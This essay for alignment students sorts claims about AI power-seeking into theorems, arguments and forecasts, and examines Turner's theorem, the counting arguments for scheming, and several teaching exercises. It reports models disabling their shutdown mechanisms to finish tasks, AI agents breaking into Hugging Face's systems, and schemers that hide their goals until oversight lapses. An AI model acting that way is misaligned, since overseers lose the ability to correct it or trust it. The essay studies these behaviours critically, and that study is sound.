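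2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first five premises are forecasts, because people alive in 2070 could check them. But the reasons for a forecast often belong to a different class. The third and fourth premises, for example, usually rest on instrumental convergence, which is an argument. The sixth premise is partly a value judgement. Some philosophers would deny that a future without humans must be a catastrophe, for example because whatever replaced us might be wiser. No observation in 2070 would settle that, so the sixth premise belongs with the arguments.

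The order of the classes isn't a ranking. A theorem about a world very unlike ours may be a worse guide to next year's AI than a single experiment, and people often have to act on arguments. Claims can also change class, as when someone proves a conjecture.

### The theorem and its assumptions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the theorem that readers have usually heard of. A small example shows most of the idea.

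An agent at a fork can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, Off, and right leads to a choice of three, X, Y and Z. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, so only that state's reward affects its long-run average reward. If the four end states are given the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a random order, there are 24 possible orders, and each state gets the 4 in six of them. Going left is best in the six orders where Off gets the 4, and going right is best in the other 18. Most orders therefore make it best to avoid being switched off, although none of them rewards survival as such.

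The proof starts with any order in which Off has the highest reward and swaps the rewards of Off and X. X now has the highest reward, so going right is best. Every order that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, but this proves only that right is best at least half the time. Swapping Off with Y and with Z gives each order that favours left two more partners, making three in total, so right is best at least three-quarters of the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, makes the same improvement, from "at least half" to "at least three-quarters", for avoiding shutdown in the original paper's slightly richer toy world.

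The general theorem assumes the following:

1. The world has finitely many states and actions, and fixed rules, which may involve chance, for how actions change the state.
2. The agent always knows which state it is in.
3. Each state has a reward, and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) achieves the highest possible average reward over unlimited time.
4. One set of long-run outcomes, D, contains a copy of another set, D′. That is, swapping the labels of some states turns D′ into part of D. Neither set shares any states with the other outcomes that could be best.

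A long-run outcome is a record of how much time the agent eventually spends in each state, such as all of it in X. For every reward function R, the theorem is then

#{R′ in orbit(R) : only D contains a best outcome} ≥ #{R′ in orbit(R) : only D′ contains one}

Here # means "the number of", and orbit(R) is the set of reward functions made by rearranging R's rewards among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues mean a comparison of this kind when they write that "most" reward functions favour something. The comparison applies to Pac-Man, for instance, if "game over" is a state the player can never leave. Most arrangements of rewards then make it best not to die at once, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

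The assumption about unlimited time matters. If each side of the fork began with a corridor and the agent cared only about the reward of its next step, it would compare the two corridors, and the number of end states beyond them would make no difference.

Even under all these assumptions, the route to more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power, roughly, by how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, one route leads to a state with access to three end states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n of them averages n/(n + 1), so the first route gives a power of 3/4 and the second a power of 2/3. But the second route is the better choice two times in three, whenever the best end state is one of the two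 it reaches.

### Has anyone proved instrumental convergence?

Readers may see all this reduced to one sentence, such as "research has shown mathematically that optimal reinforcement learning algorithms would seek power in many environments". (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does.) "Optimal" is accurate, but it means that no better policy exists, and many readers will take it to mean "very good". "Algorithms" is a mistake, because the theorem is about finished policies, not the methods that might find them. "Would" leaves out the qualification that the result holds for most reward functions, not necessarily all. A more accurate sentence is "in worlds with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning the rewards make it optimal to keep more options open".

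The same paper contains claims of several kinds, which makes it good material for a sorting exercise:

| Claim made by Turner and colleagues | Class |
|---|---|
| Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals | Definition |
| In worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open | Theorem |
| Patient optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Argument; they call it a conjecture |
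| Agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them | Argument; real shutdown would have to resemble the end state in the model |
| The main conclusions will carry over to policies that aren't optimal | Forecast |

None of these is an experimental finding. Turner and colleagues add that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power, so a reader who answers "yes, it's proved" claims more than they did. The answer "no, it's all speculation" is also wrong, because the theorem is true and makes one version of the idea precise. A good answer states what was proved and names at least one assumption that separates that result from real AI systems.

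### Rewards and the goals of a trained model

The theorem compares many reward functions, each with its own optimal policy. Developers train one model with rewards they choose, not rewards assigned at random. If they want the agent at the fork to accept being switched off, they can give Off the reward 4, which makes going left optimal. The 18 orders that favour going right have no effect on that agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that policies learned in complicated worlds are rarely optimal.

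Even knowing the reward wouldn't tell us the model's goal. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step of training changes the model by

Δθ = α · δ · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and α for the size of the step. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. The reward enters only through δ, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. It controls how strongly training reinforces whatever the model just did. Nothing in the formula makes reward the thing that the model aims for. The agent in the red-door mazes had a reward function about doors and a goal about colour. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained models might acquire.

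Turner came to think that this gap mattered a great deal. In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier explainer of the theorem. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are worlds like those described in the assumptions.) In it, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and blamed its unrealistic picture of what rewards do. Turner later wrote that the idea of trained agents as reward maximizers had led to thousands of misdirected hours of work on power-seeking theorems. Another researcher had earlier objected that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. Turner defended them at the time as a simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, and conceded the point only years later.

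Turner understood the theorem, having helped to prove it, but was mistaken about what it implied for real systems. A test on the proof would not have revealed that mistake. Researchers seldom call their own best-known work irrelevant, so Turner's admission carries some weight, but it is still one person's judgement.

Trained models may sometimes care about something close to their score, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face perhaps did. Turner objects to assuming this from the training method alone, without checking what the model learned.

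### Is the thesis strong enough to support fears of catastrophe?

Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would pursue. Thorstad identifies a third, much stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe relies on, which is that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad cares about other things too. An AI would have to care very little about other things to accept the ruin of humanity in exchange for more power.

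Thorstad argues that the 2021 theorem can't support this stronger claim, for three reasons.

One objection is that avoiding shutdown comes at the wrong place in the argument. It would help to explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. The objection is correct about catastrophe, but an agent that resisted being switched off for the sake of some ordinary goal would still be a serious problem.

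Another is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single Off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. In the fork example, ten such states would make going left the best choice in 10 out of 13 cases, or about 77%. If the count predicts behaviour, designers can make AI safe just by adding sheep-counting states. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would treat all those states alike, then the original count doesn't predict that agents will avoid shutdown either. A defender could reasonably reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to many more goals, but that reply relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed not to need one.

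The last reason is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of arrangements in which a crime scores highest, without making crime any more likely. Whether a trained AI could easily have had bad values depends on how training works, which the model leaves out.

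Thorstad has weaker evidence for suggesting that capable AI systems will learn good enough values. Part of it is a conversation in which Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Under the same five classes, this is a finding about what one model wrote in one conversation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's systems is wrong, and they did it anyway. Thorstad's main conclusion doesn't depend on this evidence, because it claims only that the leading defences of the thesis fail to establish the strong version, not that the strong version is false.

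Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Earlier theorems assumed that the agent adds up rewards over time and that its world has a particular structure. Tarsney instead uses decision trees made of choices, chance events and final outcomes, and lets the agent rank the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney treats the ranking as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney still assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives the best expected result, and admits that this is a substantial assumption. Under these conditions, power is a convergent goal on several definitions of power, though to different degrees.

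This result may not predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, suppose one option would give it control of some laboratories and another control of some television stations. An agent that wanted to develop a drug and one that wanted to change public opinion would disagree about which option gave them more power.

The prediction is better for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Let L₁ be everything that an agent could bring about after one choice, and L₂ everything that it could bring about after another. If L₁ includes all of L₂, then

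max{u(x) : x in L₁} ≥ max{u(x) : x in L₂}

for every way u of scoring the results. A choice that made every result available would therefore be at least as good as any other, whatever the goal. Time and effort count as part of the result, however, so even this gives Gallow's milk-fetching AI no reason to take over the world first.

Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both could be right. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, while Thorstad argues that no one has shown the claim is strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney is also unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, partly because training undesirable tendencies out of AI may be easier than many researchers fear.

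Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, defends the thesis by arguing that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is hard to deny if power means the ability to accomplish objectives, but it doesn't tell us whether an agent will make the effort to get more. Carlsmith concludes, more carefully, that an agent pursuing problematic objectives in ways nobody intended will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". Much of the dispute is about how often that condition holds.

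*Loss of control*, a current explainer from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is also cautiously worded. It says that AI systems with long-term goals "may" seek power. It also reports findings, such as tests in which models disabled their own shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. The explainer acknowledges that in May 2026 the evaluator METR knew of no major company that had reported clear evidence of models seeking long-term power. (The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, but seems to have had a narrower aim.) 80,000 Hours adds that such evidence might not appear until later, and might then be harder to detect. That is plausible, but readers should ask what would count against the forecast if a lack of evidence can't.

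### Amodei's complaint and a reply

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a complaint much like Thorstad's. He wrote that people who think training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He thinks the argument rests on a hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal and chooses its actions purely by their consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that their models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these.

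Readers who remember only this complaint will misjudge Amodei's position. He rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but still calls it a real risk. In his more moderate view, models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be persistent, some will be destructive, and a powerful enough model with both kinds could endanger everyone. It might even seek power because it had picked up a power-hungry personality from fiction. This view is also an argument rather than an established result. It is more robust than the one Amodei criticises because it doesn't depend on a single story, but that also makes it harder to test. Amodei also has a stake in the question, since Anthropic sells these models.

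One reply is that a model can be dangerous without having a single, tidy goal. 80,000 Hours argues that the danger depends on whether a system behaves as though it has an objective, by planning for an outcome and adapting to obstacles. Companies are training models to do this over longer and longer tasks, and a long plan usually includes getting the means to carry it out. If this is right, we may not be able to infer much about later models from the messy motives of today's.

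Amodei's side can answer that a programming model might predict that more computers would improve its chances and still just write the code, because training shaped it to write code. The two sides disagree about what training on long tasks does to a model. Researchers could test this by giving models very different assignments that the same extra resource would help with, and making that resource hard to get and against the rules to take. If models trained on longer tasks took the resource more often, whatever their assignment, that would support the reply to Amodei. If only models rewarded in training for taking such resources took it, that would support Amodei.

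## Checking whether an analogy teaches the right reason

The power-seeking theorem relies on a count of reward functions. We can infer little about a trained AI from that count unless training is about equally likely to produce each of those functions. Popular explainers often use pictures that depend on the same condition without stating it. Readers can then accept a possibly true conclusion for a false reason and feel just as sure of it, like the viewers of the physics video that taught misconceptions.

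### Teal lines and black shapes

*Deadly by Default* is a primer of about 8,000 words on the danger from advanced AI, in language that "a smart high-schooler could follow". Its author, Duncan Sabien, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to building superintelligence, but the essay gives only Sabien's view. It is undated but probably from 2024, since it treats that year's AI systems as current.

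Sabien argues that developers can't write goals into an AI and can only test for the behaviour they want and keep the systems that do well. In the first of two drawings, teal lines stand for the tests, and a black shape stands for the system the developers were trying to grow. The second shows other black shapes, very different from one another, which Sabien calls "basically just as good" at passing the same test. Even if the gaps between the lines were closed, Sabien adds, the shape could grow out of the screen into the third dimension. Sabien concludes that most of the systems that would behave properly in training don't resemble what the programmers had in mind, because "the only constraint on the AI's shape is the tests".

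The same part of the essay compares AI systems to children who only appear to follow their parents' rules. Sabien warns readers not to take that comparison too far, but doesn't give the same warning about the shapes.

The shapes came up again in a discussion on the forum LessWrong about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One critic agreed that superintelligence is terrifying but objected that the drawings give the wrong reason for worrying. They suggest a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is unlikely because it is only one of many possibilities. This reasoning works for a fair lottery because every ticket has the same chance.

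Neural networks have inductive biases, so training isn't a fair lottery among the rules that fit the training data. It tends to find simple ones. One explanation is that many settings of a network's internal numbers compute the same rule, and simple rules have more such settings because they need fewer of the numbers or still work when some are slightly off. The drawings leave this out, so a wild squiggle looks as likely as a plain square.

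Sabien's MIRI colleague asked why the omission mattered if the conclusion was still right. The critic answered with an example: all squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles. Every statement is true, but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would also lead to the false conclusion that all rectangles are squares.

### Eight kinds of message

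A small example shows how much the bias can matter. Suppose a filter has to answer yes or no to each of eight kinds of message, and its developers show it the right answers for five. A rule that fits those five answers can give either answer for each of the other three, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit. Only one of them is the rule the developers want, so if all eight are equally likely, the filter has a 1/8 chance of learning it.

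If the filter is equally likely to learn any of the eight rules that fit, the five examples give it no information about the sixth kind of message, because four of the rules output yes for it and four output no. The filter would do no better than a coin toss on anything new. Real networks do much better than that, so they can't be equally likely to learn every rule that fits their examples.

Now suppose that the filter prefers short rules. Let a rule's length be the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest program for it, and let its weight be 2 to the power of minus that length. One rule needs 3 bits and the other seven need 6 bits each. The weights then add up to

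2⁻³ + 7 × 2⁻⁶ = 8/64 + 7/64 = 15/64

Dividing each rule's weight by this total gives its chance:

| How the filter chooses | Chance of the intended rule |
|---|---|
| All fitting rules equally likely | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| Short rules favoured, and the intended rule is the short one | 8/15, or about 53% |
| Short rules favoured, and the intended rule is a long one | 1/15, or about 7% |

A bias towards simple rules can make the intended rule less likely than it would be under equal chances. This happens in the last row, where the filter favours a short rule that nobody wanted. Someone who objects to the shapes can therefore be as worried about AI as Sabien is. The two disagree about what readers should ask, and the critic thinks it's whether the rule the developers want is among those that training favours.

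### Do the designers know which lines to draw?

Sabien mainly replied that nobody knows how to choose data that would fully specify what developers want, and that anyone who thinks they do should have to show it. Sabien agreed that the preference for simple rules is real, but said it is too weak to solve the problem. Tigers, for example, are bright orange, which would be poor camouflage if their prey could tell orange from green. Deer can't, so natural selection never acted on that difference. Training might likewise produce an AI that looks simple and well behaved in every respect that developers check but is very strange in some respect they don't.

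This reply is partly right, as the filter shows. Suppose the intended rule is one of the long ones, and the developers add a sixth example that leaves four rules that fit. If the short rule gives the right answer on that example, it remains along with three long rules, and the intended rule's chance rises only from 1/15 to 1/11. If the short rule gives the wrong answer, the four remaining rules are all long, and the chance rises to 1/4. So the developers need an example on which the intended rule and its most likely rival disagree. They can choose one deliberately only if they know what the rival is, and with a large network they usually don't.

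But this reason differs from the one in the drawings. If training is regular, the same data and method reliably produce similar systems, and developers can study in advance which data lead where. If it is chaotic, two runs could produce unrelated systems, and better data might not help much. The critic thought the shapes suggest chaos while the evidence favours regularity. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that they could gradually change one trained network into another without it performing badly along the way. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that separately trained networks can represent their data so similarly that one can use another's representations without extra training.

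Neither result shows that the regular outcome is the one developers want. The MIRI colleague suggested that a system could look weird and complicated to people while following a simple pattern in the data that they had overlooked. A 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues offers evidence for this. They studied images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong label, and found that the alterations often work because the classifier relies on features that do predict the label but make no sense to people. The critic accepted this as a case of unexpected simplicity, but considered it separate from the problem that training might produce any of countless systems.

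The difference affects what a reader would want companies or governments to do. The critic thinks today's language models are fairly safe largely because they learn from human writing, which developers can inspect. On this view, the danger grows as developers rely more on rewards, which they can get wrong, and as AIs train other AIs on data that no person has time to check. A reader who believes this has more reason to care who checks the data and the rewards than one who believes that training is a lottery.

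The colleague also defended the essay's simplicity on the grounds that writers have limited time, expert sceptics are hard to convince, and appeals to intuition can move politicians and the public. Those are good reasons to leave things out, but weaker reasons to keep a misleading analogy when a better one would be just as short. The critic suggested a box behind a tree. If you see brown cardboard sticking out on both sides of the trunk, you assume there is one box, although two boxes of the same height and colour would look identical. Children can understand that example, and it teaches that some explanations that fit the evidence are much more likely than others.

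In a postscript to the essay, Sabien asks readers not to assume that a claim is false because they find a flaw in a brief summary of it. This is fair to the claim, but less helpful to readers who will go on to teach the idea, because they will probably pass on the flawed summary. After the exchange, Sabien still believed what the essay says, though with slightly less confidence, and planned in future writing to separate the claim that developers don't know which teal lines to draw from the claim that even perfect lines wouldn't be enough.

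### What should one count?

Researchers had already debated the counting argument for scheming in 2024. A scheming AI hides its real goals and behaves well until it can safely stop. An AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to behave well in training, if only to avoid correction. Many such goals exist and developers intend only a few of them, so by this argument a well-behaved AI would probably be a schemer.

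Critics replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. The vast majority of rules that fit any set of examples go wrong on new cases, yet networks get many new cases right. Turner, who had by then disowned the view of reward in the power-seeking theorems, was among those who concluded that the argument gave no good reason to expect scheming.

Defenders answered that they had never meant this argument. The critics were counting functions, which are complete lists of which answer goes with which input. Defenders such as Hubinger count something closer to the ways of building a system that behaves as required, which already takes simplicity into account. In the filter example, every rule can be written as a program of exactly 6 bits. The short rule uses only the first 3 bits, so the other 3 can be anything, and 2³ = 8 programs carry it out. Each of the 7 long rules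 uses all 6 bits, so only one program carries it out. That makes 8 functions that fit the examples but 15 programs, and if every program is equally likely, the short rule again has a chance of 8/15.

A counting argument of this second kind can succeed. Suppose the intended system takes m bits to specify and each of n schemers, all with different goals, takes L bits. Together the schemers outweigh the intended system when

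n × 2⁻ᴸ > 2⁻ᵐ, which means n > 2ᴸ⁻ᵐ

If each schemer needs 3 bits more than the intended system, nine possible schemers are enough to outweigh it. The critic of the shapes accepted that a more sophisticated counting argument might work, as long as it includes an account of how training chooses. Nobody knows n, L or m for a real network, and "simple" is hard to define. The rule "say yes if an odd number of these five switches are on" takes one line to describe, but rules of this kind are very hard for networks to learn when the switches are hidden among many others and some of the answers are wrong. Yet networks have learned to predict how proteins fold, which nobody could describe in one line.

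The defenders' answer may be incomplete, since one commenter who gave it allowed that some people might really have been counting functions and changed their account afterwards. But defeating an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Another commenter asked where the critics' low probability came from, and guessed that it rested on an informal view about inductive biases. Both sides therefore need to know what training favours, and neither can learn that by counting functions.

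### Change one feature

Writers and readers can check an analogy by changing one feature of it and asking whether the real system would change in the same way. Sabien's picture is sound in one respect, because moving a teal line changes which shapes fit, and changing the training data changes which system developers get.

Adding a thousand more strange shapes that fit the lines makes the intended shape look much less likely. The equivalent change to the filter is to add seven new kinds of message that the developers never show it, so that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit. If all the rules are equally likely, the intended rule's chance falls from 12.5% to about 0.1%. But suppose that shorter rules are more likely, that the original eight rules keep their lengths by each treating the new messages in one simple way, and that the other 1,016 rules need 20 bits each. If the intended rule is the short one,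 its chance then falls only from 53.3% to 53.1%. The drawings are persuasive because of the number of shapes, but the number of rules that fit may hardly matter in training.

It also helps to consider a change to the real system and look for its counterpart in the analogy. If developers keep the data but switch to a learning method with different biases, they may get a different AI. Nothing in the drawings matches this change, because they include lines and shapes but nothing that draws the shapes. A writer could add a pencil that draws smooth curves more easily than jagged ones, then ask which shape it would produce between those lines.

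The comparison with evolution has a similar gap. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker predicts that the goals of the first human-level AI will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it on, because history will repeat itself. Another speaker, Simplicia, objects that developers train systems for very specific tasks all the time. The check here is to replace natural selection with a breeder who chooses the friendliest animals in each generation. We would expect friendlier animals, and developers choose among behaviours much as a breeder does. In an earlier post, which a commenter quoted in the discussion of the book, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that humans bred this way would quite likely be friendly, at least within the range of behaviour we see today. Sabien answered that breeders who wanted pugs and bulldogs also got dogs with breathing problems.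 Breeding is still the better analogy, because it allows for both outcomes and draws attention to what the breeder fails to check.

An analogy can fail the check without misleading anyone. Elmore's *AI is found, not designed* describes training as a huge search through the possible settings of trillions of internal numbers. If training tried settings one by one, adding more numbers would make a good setting harder to find, yet larger networks often learn better. Training actually starts from one setting and adjusts it, so it never tries most of the others. But Elmore is answering people who ask why anyone would program an AI to be dangerous. Nobody has to, because developers don't program its behaviour at all, and that is true however the search works. The failure would matter if a reader inferred that a safe AI must be as rare among trained systems as it is among all possible settings.

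Readers can also ask what would make the conclusion false. Someone who learned from the shapes analogy only that there are many shapes will answer "if there were fewer". A better answer is that training might favour the intended system, or that developers might find examples that rule out the most likely alternatives.

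## Writing exercises and worked problems for alignment readers

Few readers ask what would make a conclusion false unless someone asks them to. Alignment researchers have written many exercises for newcomers, but these train different abilities. Some train readers to repeat an idea, and others to recognise it, apply it to a new case, or classify claims about it as theorems, findings, arguments or guesses.

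Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* (2022) lists a few dozen exercises, rated from one to three stars for difficulty. Ngo also compiled the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an eight-week course in which small groups discuss the readings and one exercise that each person chooses. Vivek Hebbar, a mentor on the research training programme SERI MATS, wrote a set of problems in 2022 for people applying to work with him. John Wentworth, another mentor there, describes a group exercise called the game tree of alignment in *MATS Models* (2022). The table compares these with Matuschak's flashcards.

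| Exercise | A typical task | What it mainly trains |
|---|---|---|
| Matuschak's flashcards | Name a type of failure from its definition | Repeating |
| Ngo's weekly course exercises | Say why agents that exploit a badly chosen reward don't show goal misgeneralization, then invent an experiment that would show it | Recognising, then applying |
| Ngo's starred list | Predict the result of an experiment, or judge whether a paper's argument holds up | Applying and grading |
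| Hebbar's problems | Say what a general argument for doom means for one particular proposal | Applying and grading |
| Wentworth's game tree | Propose a plan, find how it fails, and patch it | Applying |

### From flashcards to predictions

Flashcards can train a little more than repetition. In several questions, Matuschak asks why the authors "argue" something, so a reader who remembers the whole card also remembers that the claim was part of an argument. On another card, the reader has to give an experimental example of goal misgeneralization. In the experiment, researchers rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys in training. When the test reversed this, the agents collected far more keys than they could use.

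A small change turns this card into an exercise in applying the idea. Suppose there were 3 keys and 10 boxes in training. An agent whose goal is to open boxes picks up all 3 keys, and so does an agent whose goal is to collect keys. With 10 keys and 3 boxes, the first needs only 3 keys and the second takes all 10. The reader then predicts what each would do with 5 keys and 5 boxes. Both would pick up all 5, so watching them wouldn't tell us which goal they had learned. A reader who expects a difference remembers the story but not why the agents behaved differently in it.

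One of the easier exercises on Ngo's list asks readers to predict the result of an experiment before looking it up. Biologists kept insects in groups and repeatedly bred from the smaller groups to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their own breeding. The insects ate more of one another's young, which also keeps a group small. Readers who predicted restraint learn that selecting for a result doesn't determine how it comes about, and they can't easily claim afterwards to have known it all along.

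### Why Hebbar wanted pseudocode

In one of Hebbar's problems, applicants choose a proposal for aligning AI and a specific task, describe the training in detail, and pick two or three arguments from a well-known list of reasons for expecting disaster. For each argument, they explain what it means for this proposal, whether it is valid, and what kind of setup would make it invalid. An applicant who has only memorised "the AI will deceive its overseers" can't answer, because the answer depends on who the overseers are and what they reward.

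Another problem removes two of the usual difficulties by assuming an infinitely fast computer and an AI that only has to make as much diamond as possible, rather than serve human values. Applicants should describe a working scheme, ideally in detailed pseudocode (an informal program written for people to read). Hebbar preferred pseudocode because descriptions in words can hide how hard a component is to specify.

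The obvious answer shows what he meant. "Have the AI consider every plan and choose the one that makes the most diamond" sounds finished. As pseudocode, it is

best plan = argmax over plans p of diamond(predict(p))

and somebody still has to write the function "diamond". If "predict" produces future camera images, the function can only count things that look like diamonds, and a plan to hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera will score well. If "predict" is a vast program that the computer found by searching, it may keep track of carbon atoms in some form that nobody can recognise, so nobody knows what to count. Infinite speed helps to run the function but not to write it.

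Wentworth uses the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding human concepts inside an AI's model of the world, and reports that he and two other researchers came to it by very different routes. A newcomer who tries to write the function can run into the same problem in an afternoon.

Hebbar's problems are a poor test of ordinary readers, though, because failing to solve them doesn't show that a reader misunderstood an explainer. He expected good answers to be valuable research, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned prizes of about $5,000 for excellent ones. But Hebbar also told applicants to write down every difficulty they noticed, even if their scheme failed, and a teacher could mark that list instead of the scheme.

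Readers who can't program can practise being concrete with one of Wentworth's exercises. They read the summary of an unfamiliar paper and stop after each sentence to invent an example of what it might be about. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. Wentworth found that practically everyone complained too little.

### Proposing plans and breaking them

In the game tree exercise, players list strategies for aligning AI, how each would fail, how to patch it, how the patch would fail, and so on. When the tree becomes unmanageable, they look for problems that keep coming up. Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on less important problems, and hopes the game will lead them to the central ones sooner. About 15 participants wrote out one tree as a giant nested list, and many complained that they couldn't manage it.

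In an anonymous *Alignment Game Tree*, one proposal is to give an AI a five-minute timer and limited resources, but the AI could hand its task to another five-minute AI, which could do the same, and so on. Banning successors would require an exact definition of "successor". Another patch is to make the AI truly care about doing the task in five minutes, but a player objects that defining this might be as hard as aligning the AI. These players found the difficulty Hebbar warned about when they considered how to define "successor" and "care".

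In a game like this, players practice only the ideas that the flaws involve. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) recommends a similar game partly because specific flaws give meaning to general ideas such as instrumental convergence. Its example is a plan to build an AI that only answers questions and so has no reason to act against us. The flaw is that a rival company might build a more dangerous AI six months later. This is a serious problem, but a player could find it without knowing anything about instrumental convergence.

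Players can also misjudge what an objection claims. Abram Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Someone who reads many objections like "what if it wireheads?" could easily conclude that researchers are confident it will. The researchers mean only that rewards can't rule it out, and if a plan depended on wireheading, they would object that the AI might not do it. To practice grading objections too, players could note beside each one whether anyone has observed the failure, whether it follows from stated assumptions, or whether it is merely possible.

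### How to write an item

A teacher who wants to test one particular idea needs a shorter exercise with a known answer. These steps produce one:

1. Choose one confusion, preferably one that real readers have shown. A course objective is often too loose. For example, MIT's *Week 3* expects students to be able to "describe" the main failures of inner alignment, which they could do by repeating definitions.
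2. Write a short case that includes every fact the answer depends on. Leave out the technical terms, since readers may match words instead of thinking.
3. Change one fact so that the answer changes. Readers who judge by the general look of the story will give both versions the same answer.
4. Write out the reasoning for each version, including why the most tempting wrong answer is wrong.
5. Mark what experts dispute and say which definition the answer uses.

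The writer should then solve the item again after a few days, and ask someone else to solve it without the answer key. The coding course ARENA follows a similar order. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writer starts with something concrete, then reproduces and understands it before turning it into exercises.

Some of ARENA's exercises apply the third step to real models. *New ARENA material* (2026) describes one about a model that avoided being shut down before it had finished a list of tasks. Students change features of the model's environment to find out whether the behaviour is misaligned or has a more innocent explanation, such as confusion. In another exercise, they are given a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Both exercises train people to grade claims, but they require coding skills.

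### A cleaning robot that ignores the mess

This set addresses the mistaken belief that any failure in a new environment is goal misgeneralization. The answer options come from the DeepMind workbook: specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, capability misgeneralization and "it depends".

A company trains a robot to clean homes and gives it a point for each dirty section of floor it cleans. In the training homes, the mess was only on blue floors. In a new home, the robot skilfully finds the blue floors and polishes them, even where they are already clean. It drives past rice on the grey kitchen tiles, although its log correctly lists the rice as mess. What kind of failure is this?

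Now change one fact. The company gave points for added shine on blue floors instead of for removing mess. Everything else stays the same.

The final variation goes back to the original reward and changes what the robot does. In the new home, it bumps into white walls until its battery runs out.

To see why the reward matters, suppose the robot always has time for four sections. A training home has three dirty blue sections, one clean blue section and clean grey floors. The new home has two dirty blue sections, two clean blue ones and two dirty grey ones. Polishing removes any mess and always adds shine. The table gives the points that two possible rules would earn:

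| Rule | Training home, points for mess | Training home, points for shine | New home, points for mess | New home, points for shine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mess anywhere | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Polish blue floors | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The original case is goal misgeneralization. Both rules earned 3 points in training, so the reward didn't favor either one. The robot deserved every point it got, and in the new home it competently polishes blue floors. A reader might wrongly answer specification gaming because the company trained the robot badly. But the flaw in the training was that the homes were too similar, whereas specification gaming requires a reward for the wrong thing.

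With points for shine, the answer is specification gaming. Polishing blue floors earned 4 points in training and cleaning up mess earned only 3, so the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the robot in the new home, but they need different fixes. If the company adds similar homes to the training, the original reward will favour cleaning by 4 points to 2. The shine reward will favour polishing by the same margin, so the extra training would make the problem worse.

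The robot that bumps into walls shows capability misgeneralization. The reward was right, but no goal explains what the robot does. It may have learned the right goal or a wrong one, and we can't tell which from this behaviour. Readers who choose goal misgeneralization have probably noticed only that the robot failed somewhere new.

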